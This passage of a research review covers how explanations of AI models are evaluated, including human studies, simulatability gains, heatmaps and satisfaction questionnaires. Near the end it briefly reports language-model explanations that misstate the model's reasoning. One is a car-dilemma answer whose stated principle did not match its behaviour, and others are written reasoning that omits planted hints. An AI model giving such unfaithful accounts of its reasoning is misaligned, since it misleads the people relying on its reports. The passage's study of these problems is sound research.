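The human-complementary value measures missing information, not poor performance. A physician who ordered biopsies for exactly the wrong half of the patients would earn 0.30. But her decisions would separate the two groups perfectly, so an ideal reader could reverse them and earn 0.60. The human-complementary value would be zero, even though the physician needed help. *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making* (2025) also applies this kind of subtraction in the other direction,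 to measure how much human decisions add to an AI's predictions.

The behavioural value can be negative if an explanation misleads people. It can also exceed the theoretic value. For example, a physician who ordered a biopsy for everyone would earn 0.40, less than the best fixed choice, and could improve by up to 0.20. Guo and colleagues regard a behavioural value above the theoretic one as a sign of a badly designed task, because telling the physician that 40% of patients have the disease might have helped just as much.

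A researcher can compare explanations by giving the ideal reader each one alone and measuring how much she gains. In the hospital data, she gained more from a similar past case than from LIME or SHAP weights, but all of them gave her far less than the radiographs did. The human-complementary value was about 0.12, nearly all of the theoretic value. However, no physicians took part. Guo and colleagues generated the "human" decisions by applying rules to radiologists' written reports, so the result does not show how much information physicians would leave unused.

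### Deceptive hotel reviews

Guo and colleagues also reanalysed two experiments with real participants. The earlier one comes from *On Human Predictions with Explanations and Predictions of Machine Learning Models* (Lai and Tan, 2018), in which people tried to spot fake hotel reviews. Lai and Tan had 800 genuine reviews of Chicago hotels and 800 invented by paid workers. They trained a simple classifier on four fifths of these, and it labelled 87% of the remaining 320 correctly. Participants recruited online practised on three reviews and then judged 20, with a bonus for each correct answer. Each version of the task had 80 participants.

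| What participants saw besides the review | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 51.1% |
| The classifier's label | 61.9% |
| The label and two similar reviews, one genuine and one fake | 69.7% |
| The label and a heatmap | 72.5% |
| The label and a statement that the classifier was about 87% accurate | 74.6% |

The heatmap shaded the ten words with the largest weights in the classifier, but did not show whether a word counted for or against the review. Lai and Tan also tested a heatmap that shaded ten words chosen at random.

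In the reanalysis, real heatmaps raised accuracy by 0.10 compared with the label alone, similar reviews by 0.08, and random heatmaps by 0.07. A random heatmap contains no information about whether a review is fake, so it could only have helped by making people more willing to accept the label. Real heatmaps raised accuracy by about 0.03 more than random ones.

The published rates of agreement support this interpretation. Participants followed the label 78.7% of the time with a real heatmap and 73.4% of the time with a random one. The labels were correct 87% of the time. Someone who followed 78.7% of them without any idea which were correct would therefore have an accuracy of 0.787 × 0.87 (correct labels followed) + 0.213 × 0.13 (incorrect labels rejected), or 71.2%. Participants with real heatmaps did only about one point better. For random heatmaps, the same calculation gives 67.3%, and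 the actual accuracy was about 69%. Participants' accuracy therefore depended almost entirely on how often they agreed with a good classifier, rather than on telling its correct labels from its mistakes.

Lai and Tan take the real heatmap's advantage over the random one as evidence that people drew useful information from the shaded words. The real heatmap was more convincing, but participants who saw it were not significantly more likely to follow correct labels than incorrect ones.

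Other irrelevant details had a similar effect. Participants who read a false statement that the classifier was only 50% accurate followed it more often than participants who read nothing about its accuracy. The difference disappeared when participants also read that this meant 5 correct answers out of 10.

Accepting more labels was a good policy in this task because accepting all of them would have scored 87%. The gain of 0.10 was therefore real, but it would not carry over to a task with a less accurate classifier. A behavioural value measured on one task cannot show whether an explanation informed people or only persuaded them, unless the experimenters also test an uninformative explanation or count responses to right and wrong advice separately.

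### Beer reviews, book reviews and logic questions

Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, noticed that earlier studies reporting benefits from explanations had usually paired people with a much more accurate AI. The explanations brought people's accuracy closer to the AI's, but the AI would have done better alone. Bansal and colleagues wanted to know whether explanations could produce synergy, where a person and an AI together perform better than either does alone.

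Bansal and colleagues therefore chose tasks on which people and the AI were about equally accurate. Participants either judged whether 50 beer reviews or 50 book reviews were positive or negative, or answered 20 logic questions from a law school admission test. The AI was right about 84% of the reviews and 65% of the logic questions. The researchers recruited 1,626 people and ended up with about 100 in each group. In the review tasks, they paid an extra bonus for accuracy above 90%, which nobody could earn by copying the AI.

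One group worked without the AI. A second saw the AI's recommendation and its confidence, and the other groups saw all of this plus an explanation. For the reviews, some explanations highlighted the words that supported the AI's answer, and others highlighted the words that supported each of the two answers. An adaptive version highlighted words for both answers only when the AI's confidence was low. Bansal and colleagues also tested highlights that one of them had chosen by hand. For the logic questions, they wrote short arguments for the answers as explanations.

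On the beer reviews, people scored 82% alone, the AI scored 84% alone, and people who saw the AI's recommendation and confidence scored 89%. Adding highlights for the AI's answer gave 88%. On the other tasks too, every group that had the AI did better than either people or the AI alone, but no explanation significantly improved on the recommendation and confidence. The hand-picked highlights did no better than the automatic ones.

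Explanations of the AI's answer generally helped people when the AI was right. On the beer reviews and logic questions, they also made people less accurate when it was wrong. The averages don't show these opposite effects. On the book reviews, explanations raised accuracy by 5% even when the AI was wrong. Bansal and colleagues suggest that most people could spot the AI's mistakes on book reviews and learned to be wary of it.

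In the reanalysis of the two review tasks, the behavioural values were between -0.02 and 0.01, and the explanations contained almost no useful information beyond what people's decisions already reflected, except for highlights of the AI's answer on book reviews. Guo and colleagues conclude that the experimenters would have predicted the disappointing results if they had applied the framework beforehand.

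Two past experiments are not enough to support that conclusion. The random heatmap added no information and still raised accuracy by 0.07, so the amount of new information does not reliably predict how people will respond. The relative accuracy of people and AI explains the contrast between the experiments at least as well. If a classifier is right 87% of the time and people are close to guessing, anything that makes them agree with it more will improve their accuracy, but if both are about equally accurate, extra agreement brings no gain on average.

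The calculated ceilings are also rough. Guo and colleagues report that participants who judged hotel reviews without explanations scored about 0.1 higher than the best fixed answer, about a fifth of the possible gain. Taken at face value, these rounded figures imply that an ideal reader would be nearly 100% accurate, well above the classifier's 87%. The ceilings were also calculated from groups of similar texts, whereas participants read the texts themselves, so participants could in principle have exceeded the ceilings.

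### Questions about the model itself

The heatmaps and highlights could not give an ideal reader any new information because the questions were about the reviews, which the reader could already see. An explanation can add information when the question is about the model. For example, two models can give the same output for a patient but different outputs if the patient's blood pressure rises, and someone who sees only the original input and output cannot tell the models apart.

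Chen, Johnson and colleagues (2022), in *Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation*, tested explanations on questions of this kind, using a forerunner of the decision-theoretic framework. They trained a machine learning model, called an agent, to answer the questions from the same information that human participants would see. The agent's accuracy on new cases estimates how much useful information the participants would have, so researchers can discard unpromising explanations before paying for an experiment with people.

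In one task, the agent or person had to say whether a model's output would rise if a feature increased. In another, they had to say whether someone had filled in missing ages in the training data with the average age, which can distort a model. Chen and colleagues tested LIME, SHAP and a generalized additive model (GAM), a readable model that adds up a separate curve for each feature. They recruited 20 people for each type of information. The agents' figures below are for the largest amount of data they received.

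| Information | Effect of a feature: agent | Effect of a feature: people | Missing ages: agent | Missing ages: people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 99.7% | 69.4% | 75.9% | 48.0% |
| SHAP | 64.9% | 41.4% | 100% | 67.4% |
| GAM | 63.5% | 45.7% | 100% | 64.4% |
| No explanation | 60.3% | 48.6% | 67.3% | 40.7% |

LIME was the best explanation for the first question and the worst for the second, so no general ranking of the techniques would have served both purposes. LIME's results make sense because its coefficients estimate how the output changes as a feature changes, while a positive SHAP value does not mean that raising the feature would raise the output.

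Large differences between agents matched large differences between people, but people were much less accurate. With LIME, the agent answered the first question almost perfectly, while people were right only 69.4% of the time. Only some participants learned to use the coefficients. Chen and colleagues therefore recommend using simulations to choose what to test on people, not to replace those tests. Guo and colleagues add that the information in an explanation is only part of its potential value. A notice that a model is unreliable gives a physician little information about any one patient, but it might prompt them to look at the radiograph again.

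Guo and colleagues then applied their framework to an audit. They trained two language models, one on toxic online comments and one on harmless ones. For each test prompt, they picked one of the models at random, and the auditor decided whether that model's training data had been toxic. The auditor saw the prompt, the model's continuation and descriptions of up to five features from a sparse autoencoder. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that breaks down a model's internal activity into many features, only a few of which are active at a time.

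An ideal reader could get nearly all the available information from the top three features. The auditor's accuracy rose much less, by 0.02 with three features, 0.03 with four and 0.04 with five, and it did not improve with one or two. Guo and colleagues infer that the auditor overlooked much of the evidence and might have benefited from training.

However, the auditor was a language model, Qwen3-14B, standing in for humans, and the same model had written the descriptions of the features. The result is therefore weak evidence of how well human auditors would use the features. Even the simulated effect is uncertain, because the two sets of instructions differed in more than the explanation. Only the version with features told Qwen3-14B that it was a model security analyst. Neither version stated how common toxic training was or how answers would be scored, although Hullman considers both essential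 in studies with people. She also suggests asking auditors for a probability as well as a verdict, which would help distinguish those who missed the evidence from those who saw it but failed to act on it.

The audit is also an imperfect fit for the theorem about ideal readers, because its features come from inside the model. Two models may process a prompt differently even if they continue it in the same way, and the features would then provide information that even an ideal reader could not work out from the text. Explanations may therefore have more room to help in audits than in decisions about patients, where the relevant facts lie outside the model.

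### Whether people need to be able to check the advice

In *In Search of Verifiability*, Fok and Weld (2023) argue that an explanation produces synergy only to the extent that it lets people verify the AI's answer. In their main example, an AI says that a maze has a path to the exit. A person who doubts this would have to solve the maze herself, but if the AI draws the path, she only has to check whether it crosses a wall. She can then accept correct answers quickly and spend her time on the mazes where the AI failed.

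Most explanations, including a heatmap on a radiograph, don't let the decision maker verify the AI's answer, however faithfully they reflect its reasoning. Fok and Weld therefore consider fidelity largely irrelevant to individual decisions, though they accept that it may matter for debugging. They also acknowledge that verification comes in degrees and can work in only one direction. If an AI says a maze can be solved but shows a path that crosses a wall, its reasoning was wrong, but another path might still exist.

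Fok and Weld tabulated 29 results from earlier experiments. In 21, the explanation did not allow verification and there was no synergy. Three, including two from Bansal and colleagues, showed synergy without verification, but people had also achieved it with only the AI's recommendation and confidence. The remaining five, from mazes, trivia and other question answering, had both verification and synergy. The pattern is strong, but Fok and Weld judged for themselves which explanations allowed verification, and they did so after the results were public. The five successes also came from tasks with clear answers that people can check, and other features of these tasks may have contributed to the synergy.

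Guo and colleagues argue that an explanation can be useful even when it can't be used to verify the prediction. They think explanations help through verification only when they directly reveal the state, as a path through a maze does. An explanation can also help someone combine the prediction with what they see. If a heatmap highlights a hospital's label in the corner of a radiograph, the physician has good reason to discount the risk score, even though the heatmap doesn't prove that the patient is healthy.

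Fok and Weld disagree with Guo and colleagues less than it seems, because Fok and Weld's claim concerns synergy, whereas Guo and colleagues count any improvement. Fok and Weld also concede that people may reject advice after seeing a glaring fault in the AI's reasoning. The reanalysed experiments contain no counterexample to their claim. Heatmaps helped people judge hotel reviews, but people were still much less accurate than the classifier. On beer and book reviews, confidence scores with highlights did not help people more than confidence scores alone. The maze also shows why the ideal reader is a poor guide to which explanations people need. She would see the path at once, so drawing it would not help her, but it saves a real person most of the work.

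*Justified or Just Convincing?* (Zhu, Truong and colleagues, 2026) tests verification more directly by measuring how well readers can judge an answer after seeing the language model's written justification. The score averages readers' accuracy over four kinds of case, defined by whether the answer is right and whether a reader who sees only the answer judges it correctly. Each kind counts equally, so someone who accepts every answer scores only 0.5, however accurate the model is.

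They also asked 19 undergraduates to judge proposed answers to competition mathematics problems. The students judged 83.6% of the answers correctly without a justification and 80.9% with one. With so few participants, the small fall may be chance, but there was no sign of a benefit. For language models that had to judge without first reasoning, justifications raised accuracy from 55.0% to 84.8%. These models could not otherwise check the answer, so the result fits the idea that an explanation is worth more when people's own judgements contain less information.

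Zhu and colleagues found that adding information helped the language-model judges catch errors, but rewriting justifications in a different style did not. For mathematics, the added information came from comparing the answer with other attempts at the same problem, and for factual questions it came from an external fact-checker.

Explanations that speed up checking can still make people less careful. *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026) compared ways of helping people check an AI's answers against a document. Both relevant passages and explanations from a language model made checking faster without reducing overall accuracy. Compared with people who had only the document, those who saw the passages accepted fewer answers, while those who saw the explanations accepted more and were worse at detecting errors.

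### What the calculation requires

The framework needs cases with a known right answer. This seriously limits its use for biopsy decisions, because a hospital learns the right answer only for patients who had a biopsy. If physicians order biopsies mainly for patients who look ill, the records will not accurately represent everyone else. Guo and colleagues avoided this problem by using blood tests, but many decisions have no such substitute.

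The calculation also requires a stated utility. Physicians may disagree about how many unnecessary biopsies are worth one early diagnosis, and may judge a missed case differently in a young patient than in an old one. Guo and colleagues suggest repeating the calculation for many thresholds and reporting the lowest value. In the invented example, the feature is worth nothing at any threshold below 10% or above 70%, so the lowest value over all thresholds is zero. A researcher would have to decide which thresholds are plausible, which again requires a judgement about what matters to patients.

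Finally, the ceiling is correct only if the researcher knows everything the decision maker knows. A physician may have noticed, for example, that a patient was short of breath when the model's data do not record it. Guo and colleagues propose using the physician's decisions as evidence of this private knowledge. If an ideal reader does better with the model's inputs and the physician's decisions than with the inputs alone, the physician must know something extra, and the researcher should raise the ceiling.

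However, a yes-or-no decision shows only part of what she knows. Suppose the threshold is 50% and the patient's breathlessness raises the physician's estimate from 10% to 40%. She still declines the biopsy, so her decision doesn't show that she noticed the breathlessness. If an explanation then drew her attention to a second warning sign, the two together might justify a biopsy, and the researcher would have underestimated what the explanation could be worth.

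## Tests of whether people understand a model

Comprehension tests check whether a higher interpretability score means that people understand the model better, which is the first link between a score and a better decision. Researchers show people an explanation or a readable model, then ask them questions about the model that have known answers. People are usually asked to predict the model's output on new inputs, say whether a particular change to an input would alter the output, or spot the model's errors.

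Simulatability is how well a person can predict a model's output on new inputs. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) distinguishes two ways of testing it. In forward simulation, people see an input and an explanation and predict the output. In counterfactual simulation, they see an input, its output and an explanation, then predict the output for an altered input. For example, a physician might learn why a model gave a patient a high risk score, then predict the score the same patient would get if the edge of the lesion were smooth.

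Both are proxy tasks, meaning easier tasks that stand in for the real decision. The physician has to decide about the biopsy, and she doesn't need to guess a risk score that the computer will display.

### The gain formula

People can often predict a model fairly well without an explanation, so researchers subtract what they could do without it:

Gain = share of correct predictions with the explanation − share of correct predictions without it

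Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, also calculate a normalized gain by dividing the gain by the largest gain possible, which is 1 minus the accuracy without the explanation. Colin, Fel and colleagues (2022), in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, instead divide the accuracy with the explanation by the accuracy without it.

Suppose physicians predict whether each of two models will label 100 new patients as high risk, with and without a short rule list:

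| | Correct without rules | Correct with rules | Gain | Normalized gain | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 70 | 82 | 0.12 | 0.40 | 1.17 |
| Model B | 90 | 94 | 0.04 | 0.40 | 1.04 |

The rules for model A have three times the gain, but both sets of rules removed 40% of the physicians' errors. The three formulas always rank competing explanations of a single model in the same order, because every explanation is compared with the same accuracy without an explanation.

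All three formulas measure how much the explanation adds, not how well people understand the model in the end. The physicians understand model B better, although its rules added less. *Self-CTRL* (2026) reports a similar case with language models. Training a model to follow its own stated rules made it easier to predict, even for a predictor that had not seen the rules. That predictor's accuracy rose from 73.0% to 78.5%, which left less for the explanation to add and so lowered the normalized gain.

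These tests can also overstate how well people understand a model. If people can see the explanation while they predict the output, an explanation that gives away the output earns a perfect score. Colin and colleagues therefore hid explanations during the test, and counterfactual simulation avoids the problem by having people predict the output for a different input. People may also answer the question themselves instead of predicting the model's answer. If a model is right 90% of the time, an expert who ignores it and gives the right answer every time will predict its answers with 90% accuracy. Colin and colleagues guarded against this in two of their three experiments by ensuring the model was wrong about half of the images.

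### Which rules slow readers down

Scores based on size depend on the assumption that shorter models are easier to understand. Lage, Chen and colleagues tested which kinds of complexity affect how easily people understand sets of if-then rules in *Human Evaluation of Models Built for Interpretability* (2019). They recruited 900 people online for six experiments. The rules described the food preferences of imaginary aliens or the medicines that suited them, so participants could not rely on what they already knew.

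Lage and colleagues asked each participant three kinds of question: what the rules would recommend, whether a given recommendation fitted the rules, and whether changing one fact about the alien would change the answer. They varied the number and length of the rules, the number of new concepts the rules introduced, and how often the same facts recurred.

New concepts slowed people down most, each adding about six seconds to the time they took to reach a correct answer. Each extra rule added about one second, and repeating the same facts had no clear effect. The ranking was the same for food and medicine, although the effect of size on time was statistically significant in only one of them.

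People were also slower when a rule used a named concept defined separately than when it spelled the concept out each time, by about 13 seconds for medicines and 8 seconds for food. Lage and colleagues had expected the opposite. An interpretability score that only counts conditions would not reflect this difference.

None of these kinds of complexity significantly affected accuracy. Lage and colleagues had told participants to put accuracy before speed, and they suggest that this is why participants took longer on harder tasks instead of making more mistakes. A clinician with a few minutes per patient might not have that extra time.

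The results also come from an unusually capable group, because Lage and colleagues excluded anyone who failed the practice questions. This left 367 of the 900 participants. Even the simple rule sets may have been too hard for the rest.

### What heatmaps teach people

Colin and colleagues compared fidelity scores with how much people learned from heatmaps. They recruited 1,150 people online. In each of three sessions, a participant studied five images with a classifier's outputs and then predicted its outputs for seven new images. Some participants studied the images without heatmaps, and others with heatmaps from one of six techniques. A control group saw heatmaps that marked eye-catching parts of the image and did not depend on the classifier.

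The experiment used three classifiers. One was supposed to distinguish huskies from wolves but relied on the background, such as snow or grass. Another sorted leaves from two plant families that laypeople cannot easily tell apart. The last often confused two species of fox. Averaging the published results over the three sessions gives these accuracies for the control group and four of the techniques:

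| What participants studied | Huskies and wolves | Leaves | Foxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images and outputs only | 61.6% | 75.2% | 59.9% |
| Plus unrelated heatmaps | 58.6% | 76.7% | 56.1% |
| Plus GradCAM | 82.5% | 82.6% | 53.7% |
| Plus SmoothGrad | 74.0% | 85.0% | 55.6% |
| Plus Integrated Gradients | 71.1% | 83.4% | 58.7% |
| Plus Saliency | 65.6% | 84.8% | 60.0% |

GradCAM had a gain of 0.21 on huskies and wolves, more than half the possible gain. Its heatmaps apparently helped people notice that the classifier relied on the background. Saliency, which colours each pixel by how sensitive the output is to it, helped little with huskies and wolves but was among the best techniques for leaves. No technique helped with the foxes.

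The unrelated heatmaps improved accuracy little, if at all, whereas Lai and Tan's random heatmaps had helped people judge hotel reviews by making them more willing to accept the classifier's label. In this study, participants saw neither the label nor the heatmap during the test, so they could improve only by learning something about the classifier.

Fidelity did not predict which techniques taught people most. Colin and colleagues measured fidelity by deleting the pixels that a heatmap ranked highest, and some of the techniques with the best scores were the least useful. They suggest that focusing on fidelity may even make heatmaps less useful. The evidence for that is weak, because it comes from six techniques on the only two sets of images where heatmaps helped. They also used a single deletion measure, and GradCAM barely beat random values on a measure of that kind in Li and colleagues'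 comparison. Still, the experiment shows that researchers cannot assume that a better deletion score means a more useful heatmap.

Colin and colleagues think heatmaps failed on the foxes because they show which parts of an image a classifier relies on, but not which features of those parts matter. A heatmap may highlight the ears of both species without showing whether the classifier responds to their shape, size or colour. In support of this, software that estimates visual similarity rated the highlighted regions of the two fox species as very alike. But there were only three sets of images, so something else about the foxes could be responsible.

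*Interpretability is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2024) also found that the best technique varied with the type of image. Participants had to recognize what an image showed from only the parts that a technique had marked as most important. GradCAM's selections worked well for indoor scenes and landscapes but badly for single objects, and the selections of another technique, XRAI, showed the reverse pattern. This task is easier than predicting a classifier's mistakes, but the experiment also does not support a general ranking of techniques.

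### Conclusions the explanation does not support

People may understand what an explanation tells them and still draw false conclusions from it. In *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword*, Xuan, Small and colleagues (2024) tested this with 200 people in Britain, most of whom knew little or nothing about machine learning. The participants saw explanations of models that predicted someone's risk of a chronic disease from seven measurements, such as glucose and body mass index. The models were small decision trees and logistic regressions, and the explanations described them accurately, so errors in the explanations could not have caused any misunderstanding.

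For each explanation, participants judged two statements as true, false or impossible to infer. The explanation settled only one of them. For example, a bar chart ranked the measurements by their overall importance to the model. Participants could see that glucose mattered most, but they could not tell whether a higher body mass index would raise the predicted risk, because the bars did not show the direction of each measurement's effect.

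| Explanation | Correct about what it conveys |
|---|---|
| Map of how two measurements affect one person's result | 85% |
| Bar chart of overall importance | 68% |
| Counterfactual explanation | 53% |
| The model itself, as a tree or an equation | 50% |

People did much worse on statements that the explanation gave too little information to judge. Even with counterfactual explanations, where they did best, only 39% correctly answered that the statement was impossible to infer, compared with the 33% expected from choosing at random among the three answers. Participants who understood more of an explanation were no better at recognizing what it left out.

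Xuan and colleagues conclude that explanations that are easier to understand are also easier to misread. Their results only partly support this. People understood the map and the bar chart better than the counterfactual explanation and misread them more often. But they found the model itself the hardest to understand and still misread it more often than the counterfactual explanation. The statistical analysis found no significant difference in misreading between the model itself and either the map or the bar chart.

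Participants also rated their confidence in each answer from 0 to 100. When the explanation gave enough information to answer the question, participants who answered correctly were more confident than those who did not. When it gave too little, participants who drew an unsupported conclusion were more confident than those who chose "cannot infer", and the difference was significant for the bar chart and the model itself. The answer options may explain part of this difference, since someone may choose "cannot infer" only because they feel unsure. Even so, a physician's confidence that she understands an explanation is a poor guide to whether she has read too much into it.

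### Predicting language models

Language models can explain their answers in ordinary sentences, which makes counterfactual simulation a natural test. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth (2026) showed 28 people a yes-or-no question, such as whether all birds fly, along with GPT-4's answer. The participants then predicted GPT-4's answer to a related question, such as whether some birds fly, first without GPT-4's explanation and then with it.

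The explanations raised participants' average confidence from 3.21 to 4.38 out of 5, but their accuracy only from 61.4% to 63.4%. With so few people, such a small gain could be due to chance. The change in accuracy also depended on how the researchers had altered the question. Accuracy rose by six points when the related question supplied extra background facts, and fell by two points on one set of questions that a language model had written.

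Participants' comments suggest that an explanation helped when it stated a criterion that applied to the new question, but not when the new question changed a condition the explanation hadn't mentioned. Sometimes a plausible detail led people to abandon a correct prediction.

The gains were much larger when Hong and Roth used language models instead of people as the predictors, averaging about 0.31 for a weaker model and 0.15 for a stronger one, which depended less on the explanations. On questions that people had also answered, a language model's predictions matched people's only about 60% of the time.

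Mayne and colleagues ran a larger test entirely with language models. They asked 18 models, including leading ones from late 2025, questions such as whether a patient had heart disease, and had each model explain its answer. Five other models then predicted that model's answer for a similar case, usually a real record that differed in one or two features. The explanations raised the predictors' accuracy by 4 to 11 percentage points, depending on the model, a normalized gain of 11% to 37%.

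A model's own explanations also helped more than explanations from other models that had given the same answer, even when those models were stronger. Mayne and colleagues infer that models have some knowledge of their own decision-making that an outside observer lacks.

Between 5% and 15% of the explanations misled all five predictors. In one example, GPT-5.2 had to choose whether a car should continue straight and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. It chose to continue, citing a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve.

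These gains are compatible with Barez and colleagues' doubts about written reasoning. A model's written reasoning may omit a hint planted in the prompt but still describe, fairly accurately, how the model weighs age and chest pain in ordinary patients.

Automated tests, in which a model takes the person's place as predictor, are weaker evidence that explanations would help a person. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) warns that language models acting as predictors can bypass the explanations. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) uses a predictor even less like a human reader, trained with the same architecture as the model it has to predict. LIME was also much more useful to Chen and colleagues' trained agents than to people, so a good result on an automated test does not show that people will find the information in an explanation.

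### Apartment prices

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) provides the clearest evidence on what happens after people understand a model. In four experiments with hypotheses registered in advance, a total of 3,800 people estimated the prices of New York apartments with the help of a linear model.

Participants all saw the same eight facts about each apartment and the same predicted price, and only the presentation of the model differed. The model used either all eight facts or just two, the number of bathrooms and the floor area, and participants either saw its formula or did not. The researchers chose apartments for which the eight-fact and two-fact versions gave almost the same predictions, so any difference in behaviour had to come from the presentation.

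In the first experiment, 1,250 people each judged 12 apartments. Those given a model guessed what price it would predict, saw its prediction, and then estimated the price themselves. People who saw the formula with two facts guessed the model's predictions best, so the small, visible model was easier to understand, as a score based on model size would suggest.

However, understanding the model better did not lead them to follow it more closely. On ordinary apartments, they departed from its predictions about as much as people who saw only the output of the eight-fact model. Everyone with a model did better than a group without one, but they would have done better still by copying its predictions.

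The last two apartments tested whether people could catch large errors. The formula added $350,000 for every bathroom, whatever the number of bedrooms. The model therefore priced an invented apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms $700,000 higher than the same apartment with one bathroom. People who had seen a formula gave estimates closer to this inflated price than people who had not. Their estimates were also less accurate for a real apartment with one bedroom and two bathrooms.

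The later experiments looked for the cause:

| Experiment | People | What changed | Effect of seeing the formula on correcting large errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,250 | New York prices | Worse |
| 2 | 750 | Prices reduced to typical American levels | Worse |
| 3 | 1,000 | People made their own estimates before seeing the model | No significant difference |
| 4 | 800 | Some people saw a warning about unusual apartments | Worse without the warning, no significant difference with it |

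Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest that the numbers in the formula distracted people from the odd combination of rooms. The third experiment fits this explanation, because people had to study each apartment before any formula appeared. The fourth also fits, because its warning pointed out what people might have missed. The researchers had also suspected that people who worked out the model's price for themselves became attached to it. Such attachment cannot fully explain the harm, because the formula still did harm in the fourth experiment, which left out the guessing step.

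The warning would be harder to use in practice. In the experiment, it appeared on exactly the apartments that the model overpriced. A real system would have to detect unusual cases itself and would sometimes raise false alarms. Asking people for their own judgement first is simpler, though it takes more of their time.

The participants were laypeople judging prices with one kind of model, and a professional might notice a third bathroom at once. Still, the experiments separate the steps in the argument for interpretability scores unusually well. People understood the simpler, visible model better but didn't follow its good advice more closely, and in three of the four experiments seeing the formula made them worse at rejecting bad advice.

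### The model's answer and the right answer

In *HIVE*, Kim, Meister and colleagues (2022) tested directly whether explanations of image classifiers help people tell right outputs from wrong ones. They ran 19 studies with 50 people each, mostly on photographs of birds, and usually hid the species names so that participants had to rely on the explanations.

In one task, participants saw a single prediction with its explanation and judged whether the prediction was correct. With GradCAM heatmaps, they accepted 72.4% of the correct predictions and 67.2% of the incorrect ones. If both kinds of prediction count equally, their judgements were right 52.6% of the time, barely above the 50% expected from guessing.

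In another task, Kim and colleagues showed participants heatmaps for four possible species and asked which species the model had chosen and, separately, which was correct. Random guessing would be right 25% of the time.

| Question | When the model was right | When the model was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Which species did the model choose? | 69.2% | 53.6% |
| Which species is correct? | 71.2% | 26.4% |

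When the model misidentified a bird, people shown the heatmaps identified the model's choice about twice as often as expected by chance, but they did no better than chance at identifying the correct species.

Networks that compare parts of an image with prototypes, as Barnett and colleagues' mammogram network does, did not solve the problem. Participants who saw explanations from one such network, ProtoTree, accepted 62.8% of its incorrect predictions. Their own ratings of how similar the image was to the prototype barely correlated with the network's (0.06). People can therefore see exactly which comparison a network made and still rate the similarity differently.

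Hiding the species names made the test harder than most real decisions. A radiologist knows what tumours look like and can combine that knowledge with the heatmap. Catching a model's errors takes this kind of outside knowledge, so it is a different skill from predicting the model's outputs. Suppose a model is right about 90 patients in 100, and a physician has learned its rules well enough to predict all 100 outputs. She would get a perfect score on a test of simulatability, but she could not tell which ten outputs were wrong without other information about the patients. A colleague who had examined the patients might catch several of the errors, even if she could not predict the model at all.

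Knowing a model's rules can help people find its mistakes if they have other information and look for conflicts between the two. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues designed their unusual apartments by reading the model's formula and noticing that it overpriced extra bathrooms. Many of their participants saw the same formula, but they were trying to price an apartment rather than find where the model would fail.

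## Ratings of explanations by people and by language models

Asking people what they think of an explanation is quicker than testing what they learned from it. Researchers usually do this with a questionnaire that asks how strongly people agree with a series of statements, and they add up or average the answers. Some researchers now have language models give the ratings instead.

### Two questionnaires

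Hoffman and colleagues define explanation satisfaction as how well users feel they understand an AI system. Their Explanation Satisfaction Scale has eight statements, which users rate on a five-point scale. For example, users rate whether the explanation has enough detail, seems complete, and lets them judge when to trust the system.

To choose the statements, Hoffman and colleagues asked 35 people at a meeting of explainable AI researchers whether each of nine candidates was essential, useful or unnecessary. They dropped one about irrelevant details because many people found it confusing. Eight students and junior researchers then rated good and bad explanations of how cruise control, hurricane forecasts and phone directions work. Good explanations averaged 42.75 points and bad ones 30.00, a difference just short of statistical significance. Eight answers worth up to five points each can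 total at most 40, so the raters must have used a different version of the scale or a different scoring method. Because the bad explanations were sparse and contained irrelevant details and errors, the test could not show whether the scale detects well-written but uninformative explanations.

Holzinger, Carrington and Müller (2019), in *Measuring the Quality of Explanations*, adapted a popular software usability questionnaire into the System Causability Scale. Causability is their term for how well an explanation gives a particular user causal understanding in a particular setting. Users rate ten statements, such as "I did not need support to understand the explanations", from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), and the score is the sum divided by 50. As an illustration, one doctor rated a tool that estimates a patient's ten-year risk of coronary artery disease, and the ratings added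 up to 43, for a score of 0.86.

The lowest possible score is 0.20, and someone who answers "neutral" throughout gives 0.60. Holzinger and colleagues warn that the steps between answers may not be equal, so adding up the answers is questionable. *XEQ Scale for Evaluating XAI Experience Quality* (2024) notes that the scale was validated only in one small medical pilot, and *The Feature Understandability Scale for Human-Centred Explainable AI* (2025) criticises the scale's design for putting brevity ahead of validity.

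In *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration*, Furby, Cunnington and colleagues (2025) tested networks that first predict concepts people can name, such as "plaque" or "scale" in a photograph of skin, and then use those concepts to predict a diagnosis. Twelve people with expertise in dermatology used one of these networks to judge ten photographs, and 104 laypeople played blackjack with a network that suggested moves. Some players saw concepts such as the total value of their cards, while others saw only the suggested move. Everyone then filled in the causability scale.

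Players who had an accurate network and saw its concepts gave the highest average score, 0.78. Players who had the same network but saw no explanation gave 0.74, as high as some groups that did see explanations. This second group's score cannot have measured the quality of the explanations. Furby and colleagues suggest that the groups gave similar scores because each participant saw only one version and had nothing to compare it with.

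The dermatology experts averaged 0.68, which Furby and colleagues describe as an average result. That benchmark comes from the older usability questionnaire, where the average is about 68 out of 100. Scores on that questionnaire start at zero, unlike scores on the causability scale, so answers that earn 68 on the first would earn 0.74 on the second. The two questionnaires also ask about different things, so there is no reason to expect the same average.

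### Useful and empty explanations

Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025), in *Beyond Satisfaction*, directly tested whether ratings can distinguish useful explanations from empty ones. They asked 189 people to choose the ages at which imaginary Americans should start claiming Social Security, the public pension, to collect the most money over their lives. Participants practised on ten cases and saw the best answers. One group saw no explanations. A second saw useful ones, such as that someone with a long lifespan should claim later to get larger monthly payments. The third saw empty ones, such as that claiming at 70 would bring this person the most benefits in the long run.

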